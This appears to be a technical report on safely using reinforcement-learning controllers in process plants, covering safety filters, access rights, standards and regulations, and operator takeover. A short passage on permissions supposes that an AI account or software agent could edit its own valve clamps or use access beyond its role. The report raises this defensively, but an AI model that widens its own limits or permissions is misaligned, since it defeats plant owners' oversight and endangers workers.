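Limits in the DCS restrict the AI's commands after it has made them. Researchers have also tried to make the controller itself respect limits on the process, such as a maximum level or temperature. Bloor and colleagues distinguish statistical safety, where the process respects its limits on average, from hard safety, where it does so at every step. Process plants typically need hard safety both during training and in operation, but most of the standard methods provide only statistical safety once training has finished.

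The simplest method adds a penalty to the reward whenever the process crosses a limit. In an interview with Chemical Processing, a Yokogawa consultant describes this approach for FKDPP as a coded punishment that grows as the process moves away from the desired result. The punishment teaches the policy to avoid the boundaries but doesn't block commands, although he says the AI cannot cross them. In a more systematic version, the training software raises the penalty while the average violation is above an allowed budget and lowers it when the average is below. The limit still holds only on average, and only if the simulator behaves like the plant.

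Chance constraints are stricter, since they require the process to stay within its limits with a stated probability. One method in Bloor's survey, by Petsagkourakis and colleagues, applies that probability to all the limits jointly and tightens the limits during training. If the real maximum is 85°C and simulated temperatures vary by up to 3°C around the plan, the software trains against 82°C. The margin depends on how accurately the simulator reproduces that variation, and the stated probability doesn't account for faults that never occurred in the simulator, such as one that raises the temperature by 10°C.

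When a policy learns only from plant records, the training software must estimate the value of moves that operators never made, and it tends to favor the moves it overestimates. Conservative Q-learning lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar moves, so the policy stays close to what operators did. This reduces the risk of strange commands but doesn't enforce any limit on the process.

### Safety filters

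A safety filter checks each proposed action and changes it if necessary. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) defines the filter's purpose as avoiding "no-win scenarios", situations from which a later failure may be inescapable. The filter predicts what a command would do from the present state, whereas a clamp only compares the command with a fixed band.

Take the same column, where the level must stay below 80%, and call the distance to that limit the margin m. One kind of filter, based on a control barrier function, lets the margin shrink by at most a fixed fraction in each step. It solves a small optimization problem every minute:

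minimize (u − u_AI)², subject to m(next) ≥ 0.9 · m(now)

Here u_AI is the opening the AI requested and u is the one the filter sends on. The filter therefore changes the request as little as it can. Suppose the level rises by 0.1 point a minute for every point that the steam valve is below 50%, and the AI requests 35% to save steam, which would make the level rise by 1.5 points a minute. At a level of 50%, the margin is 30 points and may shrink by 3 points a minute, so the filter accepts the request. At 70%, the margin is 10 points and may shrink by only 1 point a minute, so the filter raises the opening to 40%. At 79%, it raises the opening to 49%, whereas the clamps would have accepted 35% at all three levels.

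The guarantee depends on three assumptions. First, the filter must correctly predict how the level responds to steam. Second, the level measurement must be correct. If the sensor were stuck at 50%, the filter would calculate a margin of 30 points and keep accepting the request until the trip. Third, the clamps must let the valve open far enough. If a disturbance added another 1.5 points a minute, the valve would have to open to 65% to stop the level from rising, but the clamp limits it to 60%. If engineers choose the clamps and the filter separately, the clamps could therefore prevent the filter from working when it is needed.

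*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that a safety filter doesn't lower the best performance a learned controller can achieve, provided that the filter is permissive enough. Engineers sometimes object that filters make learned controllers perform worse, and the proof is an argument against this, but it concerns performance in the limit of long training. If engineers make a filter cautious because their plant model is poor, it doesn't meet the permissiveness condition, and this may be the usual case in chemical plants.

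The need for a model is the main obstacle, because many of the loops that suppliers offer to automate with RL have no good model. Two recent proposals try to learn the filter as well. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the small optimization problem but uses RL to find its parameters. Because the problem keeps its mathematical structure, the method can still produce a formal certificate that the filter remains safe over time, which is difficult for an ordinary neural network. In numerical tests, the filter intervened less and needed less computation per step than a conventional filter with an explicit model. *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (2025) learns a filter either from an expert controller or by RL. Its safety guarantee allows for learning errors but covers only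 the version that learns from the expert, and its tests are simulations of vehicles. Neither result comes from a working process plant, where the equipment changes after the filter is trained.

### Confining RL to recipes and PID tuning

Another approach limits what the learned software may choose. Brandner and Lucia (2025), in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a reactor that makes a polymer in batches. Just before each of the batch's three phases, their software chose a few numbers, 14 in all, such as how fast to increase the feed, the target temperature and the gains of the PID controller that holds it. The recipe's steps and the PID loops stayed in place, and the software didn't set the feed or the cooling directly.

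Brandner and Lucia tested the recipe-based controllers on 50 batches with different starting conditions. These controllers violated no constraints and finished more than an hour sooner on average than a fixed recipe. Brandner and Lucia also trained 288 controllers that set the feed and cooling directly. Only 58 of these completed all the batches, and the best one violated constraints in 1.54% of all states. The comparison favors the recipe-based controllers, since the direct controllers had penalties but no safety filter. However, the gap is wide, and the recipe-based controllers were easier to train.

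Brandner and Lucia argue that the recipe and the PID loops should be safe within a range of settings that experts have certified. Confining the AI controller to that range doesn't give a mathematical guarantee, and its safety depends on how good the certification is. Experts would have to check combinations as well as single values, because a high gain may be safe at a low feed rate but cause oscillations at a high one. Fifty batches without a violation don't rule out rare failures. Even if 6% of all batches violated a constraint, a test of 50 would have no violations about one time in twenty.

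### Who can change the limits, the model and the reward

Limits protect a plant only while their values stay unchanged, so it matters who can edit them. The AI's computer connects to the DCS through a gateway, a server that passes data in both directions. According to the Yokogawa consultant, the company develops and trains the model off-site, then installs a small program that needs only an OPC connection to the DCS. OPC is a widely used standard for exchanging plant data and can carry commands as well as measurements.

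Control systems often store a loop's output limits in the same block as its setpoint and mode. If engineers give the AI's account the rights of an operator or, worse, an engineer, the account may be able to raise a steam valve's upper clamp from 60 to 100% through the same connection it uses to request 70%. The clamp then limits the AI only as long as the AI doesn't change it. The gateway should reject any write that isn't on a short list, and the DCS should enforce the same list in case the gateway fails.

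| Item | AI's account | Operator | Control engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements and actual valve opening | Read | Read | Read |
| Requested valve opening, watchdog counter | Write | Read | Read |
| Loop mode, AI on or off | Read | Write | Write |
| Band of 30 to 60% | Read | May narrow it | Write, after approval |
| Rate limit, watchdog time | Read | Read | Write, after approval |
| Model and reward | No access | No access | Write, after approval |
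| SIS trip settings | No access | Read | No access; safety engineers only |

An FKDPP policy only calculates valve moves, so it couldn't use extra permissions. An intruder who takes over the computer it runs on could, and so could a software agent that chooses its own steps and tools. A narrow list of permissions protects against both, and also against an engineer who connects the program to the wrong loop.

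CISA recommends that plants push data out of the control network to the AI without giving the AI permanent access. This works well for an advisory system, because a person relays its recommendations to the control network. A closed-loop AI has to send commands itself, so either it runs inside the control network or the plant accepts an inbound path and checks everything that arrives. Google chose the second arrangement for its data centers. CISA also wants logs to identify the AI separately from users and other machines, which would let investigators tell after an incident whether the AI or a person had moved a valve.

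The model and the reward are harder to protect than a clamp because the supplier often holds them. Changing the reward's weight on steam use from 3 to 5 changes how close the column runs to its limits, without touching any setting in the DCS. With Yokogawa's *AI Control Learning Service*, customers use a cloud account to build a simulator and train a control model, normally for one input and one output. Someone who gets into that account could presumably alter a model before it is installed. The plant needs its own record of which model it tested and a way to confirm that the installed file is identical, for instance by comparing their digital fingerprints.

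### Changing a model that already runs the plant

Process plants have a procedure called management of change. Before anyone alters equipment, software or operating limits, engineers describe the change in writing, examine what could go wrong, obtain approval, train the people affected and update the documents. For an AI controller, the procedure should cover new models, rewards, input lists and clamps. Changes to the plant should also prompt a review of the controller. If a new steam valve has twice the capacity of the old one, opening it to 60% delivers roughly twice as much steam, so the old clamp no longer limits steam flow as intended and the AI's training no longer matches the plant.

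A frozen model is manageable because engineers have tested the version that runs. However, it gradually becomes less accurate as heat exchangers foul, catalysts age and the feed varies. An article in PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025) credits FKDPP with maintaining control without re-tuning, which would reduce maintenance. That may be true for months or a year at a time, but Yokogawa refined the Yokkaichi model in 2022.

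A model that keeps learning while it controls the plant could adapt to such changes by itself. It could also learn the wrong behavior from a drifting sensor, and nobody would have reviewed its updates. At Yokkaichi, operators entered the AI's values by hand for three months before engineers let it control the valves. A model that updates itself every night cannot be tested this way. Limits outside the model would still apply, but safe operation would depend on them more, since the engineers who chose them would no longer know the policy they were limiting.

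The practical compromise is to keep the frozen model controlling the valve while a copy trains on new data elsewhere. Engineers compare the two on recorded upsets and in the simulator. CISA likewise advises testing on non-production equipment, including real hardware connected to a simulated process, before a system moves to the plant. If the copy is better, engineers install it under management of change and keep the old version ready. Another option would be to let the software learn only within a certified range of PID gains, which would allow some adaptation while limiting the possible controllers.

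### Which barriers are independent of the AI

A barrier is independent if the failure that misleads the AI doesn't also disable the barrier. The table shows what each barrier usually shares with the AI and whether it would catch the stuck level sensor.

| Barrier | Usually shares with the AI | Catches the stuck level sensor? |
|---|---|---|
| Input checks | Sensors, engineers | Only with a test for frozen signals |
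| Test for conditions outside training | Sensors, computer, training data, engineers | Perhaps, if other readings disagree |
| Penalties and safety filters | Sensors, computer, engineers, often the model | No |
| Clamps and rate limits in the DCS | Engineers; also the network if the AI's account can edit them | No |
| Watchdog in the DCS | Network | No |
| Operator who switches the mode | Sensors, screens | Only by checking another source |
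| Interlock in the DCS | Often sensors | Only with a different sensor |
| SIS | Little, if it has its own sensors, logic and valves | Yes |

The DCS enforces the clamps, so they hold even if the AI's computer sends bad values. But the people who chose the 30% and 60% limits may have used the same simulator that trained the AI. If that simulator underestimates how quickly the level responds to steam, the policy and the clamps will be wrong in the same direction. An engineer could avoid this shared error with little extra work by setting the clamps from plant records without consulting the simulator.

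Even the SIS may have hidden links to the AI. If their level transmitters share one pipe connection, a blockage there will make both read falsely, and one technician may calibrate both with the same faulty instrument. The AI can also change how often the plant needs the SIS. Suppose the SIS fails to act once in a hundred times that the level reaches the trip point. If the level gets there once in ten years, the protection fails about once in a thousand years. An AI that saves steam by running the level higher might bring the column to the trip point once a year, and the protection would then fail about once in a hundred years, although nobody had changed the SIS.

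## Official guidance and standards

A company that wants an AI to move a valve has to convince its managers, its safety department, the authorities and sometimes its neighbors that this is safe. Engineers can cite decades-old standards for interlocks and safety instrumented systems (SIS), but they had almost nothing comparable for learned controllers until Japan's ministries wrote guidance for plants.

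The Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, made up of the economy ministry, the fire agency and the health and labor ministry, published its *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* in November 2020. The second edition came out in March 2021 and seems to be the latest. According to the Fire and Disaster Management Agency's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability*, it explains how an AI assessment fits with the hazard studies plants already carry out, and adds seven records of real projects.

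The council had interviewed companies about what held them back. One plant owner would trust AI only with unimportant equipment, but added that such equipment might not need maintenance. A supplier complained that it struggled to convince customers that its AI was reliable.

The Guidelines cover one machine-learning component in one plant, so a company that installs the same software at a second site has to assess it again. They don't cover hardware faults, conventional software, staff procedures or cybersecurity. The company assesses each learned component in a system separately. Separate assessments would leave a serious gap at a plant like Fadhili, where several FKDPP agents share one process, because two agents that each pass can still work against each other.

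### Quality in use, external quality and internal quality

The council's guidance takes its structure from a general guideline on machine learning quality by Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST). A company begins with quality in use, which is what the people who run the plant need from the whole system. For an AI that moves a steam valve, this could be "keep the level at the bottom of the column within its safe range in all weather".

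External quality is what the learned component must deliver to make that possible, such as requesting only valve openings between 30 and 60%. The company sorts both kinds of requirement into risk avoidance, which concerns harm from a single wrong output, and performance, which concerns average results over a long period.

Internal quality covers how developers build and maintain the component. The council lists eight aspects, including whether the developers worked out which situations the AI will encounter, whether the data cover them, how the model behaves on new data, and whether quality lasts once operation starts. Some of these conflict. If heavy rain falls in 2% of hours, a data set that matches real conditions contains 2% rain, which may be too little for the AI to learn to handle it. The council asks developers to balance matching real conditions against covering rare ones but gives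 no formula.

The strictness of the internal requirements, from Level 1 to Level 3, depends on the external requirements. For performance, a company sets the external level at 0, 1 or 2, based on how demanding the AI's targets are and how firmly it must meet them. For risk avoidance, the company uses a more elaborate procedure to set the level at 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 1.

### Choosing a risk-avoidance level

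The numbering of the AI levels comes from functional safety, the engineering discipline behind the SIS. Its standards rank protective functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. A SIL 1 function that must act only occasionally may fail between one in ten and one in a hundred of the times the plant needs it, and each higher level is ten times more reliable. The AI's level 1 corresponds to SIL 1, although meeting it doesn't certify the AI for SIL 1. Levels 0.2, 0.1 and 0 subdivide the range below SIL 1, where the older standards make no special demands.

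A company first decides whether it needs a new SIL assessment of the plant's safety systems. If the existing hazard studies show that the plant is safe, or if proven safety systems protect it whatever the AI does, the company can start with the following table.

| Worst result of an AI error | AI's output goes straight to the plant | Person checks the AI's decision | AI only supplies information |
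|---|---|---|---|
| Death, disabling injury, or direct damage of 100 million yen or more | SIL assessment | SIL assessment | SIL assessment |
| Injury needing medical care, or damage of 10 million yen or more | SIL assessment | SIL assessment | 0.2 |
| Scratches, or damage below 10 million yen | SIL assessment | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Same, but people can easily avoid the harm | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| No injury and negligible damage | 0 | 0 | 0 |

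Ten million yen was about $90,000 in March 2021, which is not much for a refinery. Direct damage covers repairs, cleaning and emergency response, and companies may also count lost production.

If the AI moves the steam valve itself and its worst error would cause 5 million yen of damage to the reboiler, the table requires a SIL assessment unless the company changes the design, for instance by having an operator confirm each move. Engineers then work out how much of the plant's protection depends on the AI. The council prohibits the design if that share is SIL 2 or higher. The AI gets level 1 if the share is SIL 1, and level 0.2 if it has no safety function.

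An AI whose moves an operator checks would also get 0.2 in this example. So once the SIL assessment shows that the closed-loop version has no safety function, both versions must meet the same data and testing requirements, even though an operator checks the moves of only one. For direct control, the method adds a study of the surrounding protection but does not always require a better AI.

The distinction between the last two columns is hard to apply. An AI that proposes a valve opening could be supplying information or making a decision that the operator confirms. In the second row of the table, this distinction determines whether the company needs a SIL assessment. Operators who enter nearly every value the AI proposes would in practice be confirming its decisions, regardless of the wording in the project documents.

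*原子力分野の AI品質に係る基本的な考え方の開発*, by 河合, 小野寺 and colleagues, describes a draft for nuclear plants that builds on the Guidelines. The draft keeps the three kinds of quality but reworks the simple method for choosing a risk-avoidance level.

### Barriers that correct the AI and barriers that ignore it

Under the council's guidance, an external safety mechanism monitors the AI's output and limits or replaces it, as the clamps in the DCS do. The company may lower the AI's level by one step, such as from 0.2 to 0.1, if the mechanism runs constantly and engineers designed it on the basis of a SIL assessment. A clamp that an engineer simply typed into the DCS would not qualify.

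A safety system independent of the AI, such as a safety instrumented system (SIS), brings the equipment to a safe state regardless of the AI's inputs, calculations and outputs. It can receive far more credit than a clamp, because the company may take it into account when judging the worst result of an error. If the SIS prevents all injury and direct damage, the level drops to 0 and the Guidelines set no special requirements for the AI.

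This is partly sensible, since a proven trip system deserves more trust than a neural network. But the table doesn't account for how often the AI brings the column to the trip point. It assumes that all errors are frequent, which is cautious, yet it lets the company treat the SIS as if it always worked. An AI that trips the column every year and one that trips it every ten years could therefore both get level 0.

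The council lists interlocks and alarms among independent systems. By its own definition, an interlock that reads the same level transmitter as the AI shouldn't count as independent. An alarm also depends on an operator who notices it and acts in time.

### The council's example of optimizing a process

Section 3.3.5 of the Guidelines assesses an example AI that searches for better operating conditions. The AI is trained by reinforcement learning, partly in a simulator, and the operator decides whether to use its values. The example also assumes an external safety mechanism and an independent shutdown system. For this setup, the council assigns a level between 0 and 0.2, but warns that other systems may need a different level.

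A refinery switches to a different crude oil about every three days, and an experienced operator spends about half a day adjusting more than ten variables. An AI system from the engineering company Chiyoda calculates values during the switch and shows them to the operator.

Several of the council's recommendations also apply to closed-loop control. Developers should verify the simulator, include disturbances such as weather, and check that new raw materials stay within the range the AI has learned. They should test the AI before putting it into use, even if it will keep learning on the plant. They should restrict an optimizer's output range, because pushing toward a limit can make the process less stable. They should also update the model after changes to equipment or procedures, which seems to conflict with the claim that the Yokkaichi model could stay in use "as is" after the plant was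 modified.

The Guidelines contain no comparable example of an AI that moves valves itself, although their table requires the most work for that case. In slides explaining the emphasis, the same ministries say they expect AI mainly to support human decisions for now, and eventually to judge and respond by itself.

### The ENEOS record

One of the seven records describes direct control. It concerns ENEOS and Preferred Networks and dates from March 2021, nine months before ENEOS (2021) announced the two-day run at Kawasaki. The council's *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021) shows the AI's output going straight to the plant, with interlocks and safety valves as safeguards, so the system falls in the strictest column of the table.

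To avoid risk, the companies required the AI to keep its outputs within the range that is safe for the equipment and to report "this is an unknown field" when the plant enters conditions outside the AI's training. They promised to limit how often the AI mistakes unfamiliar conditions for familiar ones.

That rate is difficult to measure, because unfamiliar conditions are by definition missing from the training data. Developers could leave one type of crude or one summer of records out of training, then check whether the model recognizes them as new. Even if it flagged 20 out of 20 such cases, it might still miss up to one in seven others (at 95% confidence). The summary gives no target for the rate and no test result. It also doesn't state what happens after the message appears, which matters more than the message itself. The AI might stop controlling the valves or keep moving them while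 an operator decides what to do.

For performance, the companies wanted as close as possible to zero DCS alarms caused by disturbances, and a combined value of production and energy savings above a set level. They gave the second target the top performance level, 2. An alarm count is easy to collect but can hide a growing problem. If deposits build up in a heat exchanger, the AI may compensate by opening a valve a little further each week. No alarm sounds until the valve is fully open, which leaves the operators no room to correct the problem. A plant would need to track the valve's average opening as well as alarms.

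The published summary gives no risk-avoidance level for the system, no safe range and no result from a SIL assessment. ENEOS has since put its AI into regular operation on two units, including the crude unit, which was not part of the 2021 record. Because the Guidelines treat each installation separately, the crude unit would need its own assessment.

### The Yokogawa and JSR record

According to the record for the butadiene column at Yokkaichi, the AI had much less authority in March 2021. At this advisory stage, it calculated values that would save energy, and the operator judged from experience whether to use them. The AI took over the valves in January 2022.

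Yokogawa and JSR also required the AI to stay within the safe operating range. Their other safety requirement was stable output under varied conditions, which they planned to check by keeping the "prediction accuracy of operating parameters" above a certain level. This is a strange measure for reinforcement learning because, as the Guidelines explain, RL has no correct answers in its training data. The accuracy must be relative to something else, which the summary doesn't identify.

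The companies tested the AI on a year of plant data, so they most likely compared its choices with the values operators had chosen. If so, the measure would penalize the AI for improving on the operators. For example, if an operator opened the steam valve to 50% and the AI would have kept it at 44% by using more waste heat, the AI would score worse even though it saved steam. A better test would compare predicted and actual levels after each move, but that requires applying the AI's moves to the column. JSR did this only later, first with operators entering the AI's values and then with the AI in direct control.

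The change to direct control moved the project from the most lenient column of the table to the strictest. In the third row, for example, the result would change from level 0.1 to a full SIL assessment. JSR did assess the safety of the new arrangement, but the council's collection covers only the advisory version, in which the AI could do the least harm. TimesTech's *Yokogawa's Autonomous Control AI Officially Adopted*, which reproduces the companies' announcement, reports a field test of almost a year but does not give a risk-avoidance level.

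### What IEC 61511 demands of ordinary control

IEC 61511, the standard for the SIS, can affect AI without mentioning it. The standard classes the DCS and its loops as the basic process control system, which a company must keep separate from the SIS unless it builds that system to the full safety standard. The two systems may share a sensor or valve only if analysis shows that its failure won't both cause a dangerous situation and stop the SIS from responding.

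The 2016 edition also requires engineers to assume that the ordinary control system fails dangerously at least once every 100,000 hours (about 11 years) on average. They may count a protective function inside that system, such as an interlock in the DCS, as reducing the risk by a factor of ten at most. If the control system caused the problem, they may count only one such function, and it must be independent of the part that failed.

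If a company accepts a ruptured column once in 10,000 years, and control failures could rupture it every 11 years, the protection must reduce the risk by a factor of about 900. A DCS interlock may account for a factor of 10, which leaves the SIS to provide 90, within SIL 1. If the interlock shares a transmitter with the failed loop, it doesn't count, and the SIS must provide all 900, which requires SIL 2.

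A learned controller makes the first number in this calculation uncertain. Yokogawa counts three years of full operation at Yokkaichi. Three years without a dangerous failure would show only that the rate is probably below one a year. An engineer who used that upper bound would need a total risk reduction of 10,000. After counting the interlock, the SIS would have to provide a reduction of 1,000 instead of 90. Experience with one column can't justify the 11-year figure, so a company that uses that figure is relying on the clamps and fallback around the AI. The standard permits this, but the company has to show that those barriers work when the AI fails.

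### AI inside the safety function

Replacing the trip logic with a learned model would be a much larger step. A footnote in the Guidelines places machine learning among programs written in unrestricted languages, for which IEC 61511 refers readers to the stricter general standard, IEC 61508. That standard advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. The council also bans AI functions at SIL 2 or higher.

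ISO and IEC addressed the question in a 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469. It sorts uses of AI by their connection with the safety function:

- At usage level A, the AI works inside the safety system, either making its decisions (A1) or doing a supporting task such as diagnosis (A2).
- At level B, engineers use AI only to develop the system.
- At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly.
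- At level D, separation and limits on its behavior prevent any effect.

An AI that moves a steam valve would usually belong at level C, because it can change how often the SIS has to act. Separate SIS sensors and valves prevent the AI from disabling the trip but not from causing more trips, so they would not usually justify level D, which a supplier will be tempted to claim.

The report also divides the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and check Class I with existing safety standards, Class II needs additional methods, and no known methods are sufficient for Class III. A small decision tree that an engineer can read might be in Class I, whereas a learned policy with thousands of weights would be in Class II at best. ISO and IEC have planned a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, with parts for requirements, guidance and examples. It can set requirements because it is a technical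 specification rather than a technical report.

### Guidance on AI in operational technology

In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance, cited earlier for its advice on fallback thresholds and logging, applies to water works and power stations as well as refineries. It covers language models as well as the predictive models that Yokogawa and ENEOS use.

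The agencies ask operators to understand the risks of AI, check whether a particular use is justified, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and fail-safes. Checking whether the use is justified matters most for process control. Operators should compare AI with established methods before choosing it, and at a crude unit that would mean seriously considering model predictive control (MPC). The agencies say people are responsible for functional safety and strongly advise against letting language models make safety decisions.

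They also want suppliers to disclose any AI in their products and customers to be able to switch it off. This will matter more as AI becomes a standard function in control systems, because a plant might otherwise acquire it in a routine software update.

### Where the EU AI Act draws its line

The EU AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on "high-risk" AI systems. AI in a plant can fall into this category if it is a safety component in critical infrastructure, such as the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, or in a product that EU law already requires an outside body to check for safety, such as some pressure equipment. In 2026 the EU postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second.

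The list of infrastructure doesn't include chemical production or oil refining, so in Europe the first route would not cover a chemical column like the one at Yokkaichi or a crude unit like the one at Kawasaki. The second route could still apply if the AI were part of a device that protects the column from excess pressure. An AI that only saves steam by moving two valves would probably not qualify, even if the column's contents were dangerous.

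A gas plant is a closer case, because EU law on the resilience of critical infrastructure includes companies that treat natural gas. A European equivalent of Fadhili could therefore count as part of the gas supply. It is less clear whether its AI would be a "safety component". The Act's definition includes components whose failure endangers people or property, and a failed amine controller could let hydrogen sulfide into the product. But an explanatory recital describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it directly and aren't necessary for it to function. On this reading, an amine controller isn't a safety component, because the plant needs it to function.

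Waterworks are clearly on the list. The recital gives water pressure monitoring as an example, so an AI that watches for dangerous pressure would be high-risk, while one that schedules pumps to save electricity might not be. Chlorine dosing, like the amine controller, is hard to classify because a wrong dose can harm thousands of people, yet dosing is part of normal operation. Under the narrower reading, an AI that only monitors pressure would face more duties than one that sets the chlorine dose.

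The supplier of a high-risk system must manage risks, check its data quality, keep automatic logs and design the system so that a person can override or stop it. If the system is high-risk because it is used in critical infrastructure, the supplier carries out the conformity assessment itself. A system already in service when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, and companies will probably argue about whether retraining a model counts as a significant change.

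Whether the EU AI Act applies also depends on the control method. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines leave much classical mathematical optimization outside the definition of AI. Under that definition, an online linear program like the one at Pembroke could write 18 setpoints and not count as AI, while a learned model that writes two could count.

### Which texts bind a plant

Japan's fire agency sent local authorities the guidelines for assessing AI reliability in plant safety as advice under the law on fire services, according to the notice *プラント保安分野における AI信頼性評価ガイドラインの改定について* (2021). The council says the guidelines neither relax nor interpret existing law. NITE (2022), Japan's National Institute of Technology and Evaluation, proposed using them to evaluate technologies that lack field data, but applicants would assess themselves using the council's form. The newer general guidelines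 are no stricter, since AIST's third edition (2022) of the guideline on which the plant version is based leaves adoption to companies. Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, updated in March 2026, also rely on voluntary measures, according to the OECD's *プラント保安分野AI信頼性評価ガイドライン* page.

IEC 61511 isn't a law, but regulators give it weight. US rules require plants with large amounts of dangerous chemicals to follow accepted good engineering practice, and the workplace safety regulator recognizes the American version of the standard as such. The Seveso III Directive requires European sites that hold dangerous substances above certain quantities to prevent major accidents. Both the US rules and the directive require companies to review changes to a process before making them, which would ordinarily include letting new software control a valve.

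| Text | Force | Effect on AI outside safety functions |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese plant Guidelines | Advice | Recommend a limited output range, testing and updates |
| IEC 61511 | Standard; regulators may expect it | Caps the reliability and risk reduction that ordinary control can claim |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Information | Identifies indirect effects on safety functions |
| Guidance from CISA and partners | Advice | Recommends oversight, fallback and a comparison with other methods |
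| EU AI Act | Law; high-risk duties from December 2027 and August 2028 | Perhaps some duties, if its failure endangers people and it falls under either route |
| Seveso III and US process safety rules | Law | Require a review of the change and its hazards, whatever the software |

None of these texts sets a maximum number of valves, a permitted speed or a minimum period of advisory operation for an AI that stays outside the safety functions. The plant's owner chooses those limits, and the binding rules require it to justify them in its hazard studies, which outsiders rarely see.

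## Evidence from operators and accidents on human takeover

Plants that let AI move valves count on operators to notice trouble, stop the AI and run the unit by hand. At Yokkaichi, where operators are the only fallback, several phoned a colleague during the 2022 trial to ask whether they could stop the AI. Two well-documented accidents and research on operators suggest that takeover is less reliable than plants assume, although none of this evidence comes from a plant with a learned controller.

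### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that operators may matter more as control systems become more advanced. She pointed out that designers automate the tasks they understand and leave people the rest, which usually includes abnormal conditions, so operators do the hardest work with the least practice.

Experienced operators bring a process to a new level smoothly and with few adjustments, while novices make it swing around the target. The skill lies in judging when and how far to move a valve, and it fades without use. Operators who have watched an automatic system for years may therefore take over like novices and make the process swing. They can't easily tell whether the swings come from the original fault or from their own adjustments. At Yokkaichi, the AI has taken over about 48 valve adjustments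 per 12-hour shift, which used to keep operators in practice.

Operators also lose knowledge of the process, because people learn how a plant behaves by controlling it. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on skills their operators had learned under manual control, which later generations of operators wouldn't have.

Operators controlling a plant also have a mental picture of its present state and what they expect it to do next. Building that picture takes time, so operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over. An operator who must take over immediately from an automatic system has only minimal information.

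Operators can miss warning signs because even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Keeping a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing them. Bainbridge concluded that plants have to rely on alarms for this monitoring. A controller can also hide failing equipment by compensating for the fault until the controller reaches its limit. Because companies install controllers to make better decisions than people, operators can't check each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

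Operators usually take over when something is already wrong. They then need more skill and a lighter workload than usual, but are likely to have less skill and more work.

Bainbridge drew on older studies and ran no new experiment. The point about fading skill fits Yokkaichi well. The half-hour limit on sustained attention fits less well, because it comes from tests in which people watched for rare signals, and control room operators usually have other loops to manage. That work keeps them alert but gives them no practice on the column the AI runs.

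Training may not be enough to keep operators alert. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, cites Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that complacency affects experts as well as novices and resists training. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025), a review, describes a trade-off in which more automation improves routine performance but weakens monitoring and the response to failures. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI agents wears down the abilities it requires, but they don't test process operators.

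### Experiments on a simulated plant

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested 92 volunteers, in four groups of 23, on a simulated formaldehyde plant and analyzed data from 87 of them. The first group had ordinary alarms and paper procedures. The second had a system that filtered out less important alarms, the third also had on-screen procedures, and the fourth also had an AI adviser. The adviser detected faults early, explained their likely consequences and gave a shortened list of recovery steps.

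Each volunteer faced three failures that required manual action. The table gives the main statistically significant differences. Each column shows the effect of adding one kind of support to what the previous group had. The table omits on-screen procedures because they had little effect.

| Failure | Filtering alarms | Adding AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Tank pressure control fails | Fewer alarms | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms |
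| Main nitrogen supply fails | No clear difference | Faster and more accurate response, safer outcomes |
| Reactor cooling control fails, with a flood of alarms | Longer control of the temperature, fewer cases of severe overheating | More alarms acknowledged, no other clear difference |

The AI adviser thus helped in the two simpler failures but did little in the hardest one, where the plain alarm filter helped. The filter's benefit is less certain than it appears in the table, because the comparison between the first two groups involved 31 statistical tests. One or two differences would probably be statistically significant by chance, and the result for overheating was only narrowly significant (p = 0.034). Still, a plant preparing for takeovers should probably fix its alarms before it buys an AI adviser.

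The experiment doesn't test Bainbridge's main points. Most of the volunteers were master's students in chemical engineering, and the average age was 25. In the first two scenarios the fault began one minute after the start, and the third lasted 18 minutes, so the volunteers had no time to get bored or lose skills. They also knew that something would go wrong. The adviser helped them with faults that the researchers had planned, after conventional controls had failed. If a learned controller failed instead, the advice would have to come from separate software that doesn't share its errors.

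*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes a related experiment that used the same kind of simulator and compared a group with AI support to one without. The AI panel showed the cause of a predicted failure before the alarm. A similar head start could explain much of the faster reaction in the 2025 experiment. Advice can also slow people down. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

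### Alarm load

If operators rely on alarms instead of watching the process themselves, they need few enough alarms to deal with each one. The best-known benchmark comes from EEMUA 191, a guideline by an association of equipment users. According to Emerson, it recommends that an operator receive no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation. That is at most 72 in a 12-hour shift, or 4,320 in a 30-day month for one continuously staffed position.

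According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Digitalization paying off for Rompetrol's Petromidia refinery*, the Petromidia refinery in Romania used to produce more than two million alarms a month, and Emerson says its software helped cut this to fewer than 50,000. Two million a month is about 46 a minute, more than any crew could read. Many came from faulty settings that, for example, made alarms switch on and off repeatedly or stay on during normal operation. Engineers used the software to find these alarms, then changed their limits and priorities.

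Emerson says the refinery now meets the benchmark. With close to 50,000 alarms a month, it would need about 12 operator positions sharing them evenly to do so, but the published figures are for the whole refinery and don't include the number of positions. They also describe normal operation, whereas a takeover is more likely during an upset, when alarms come in bursts.

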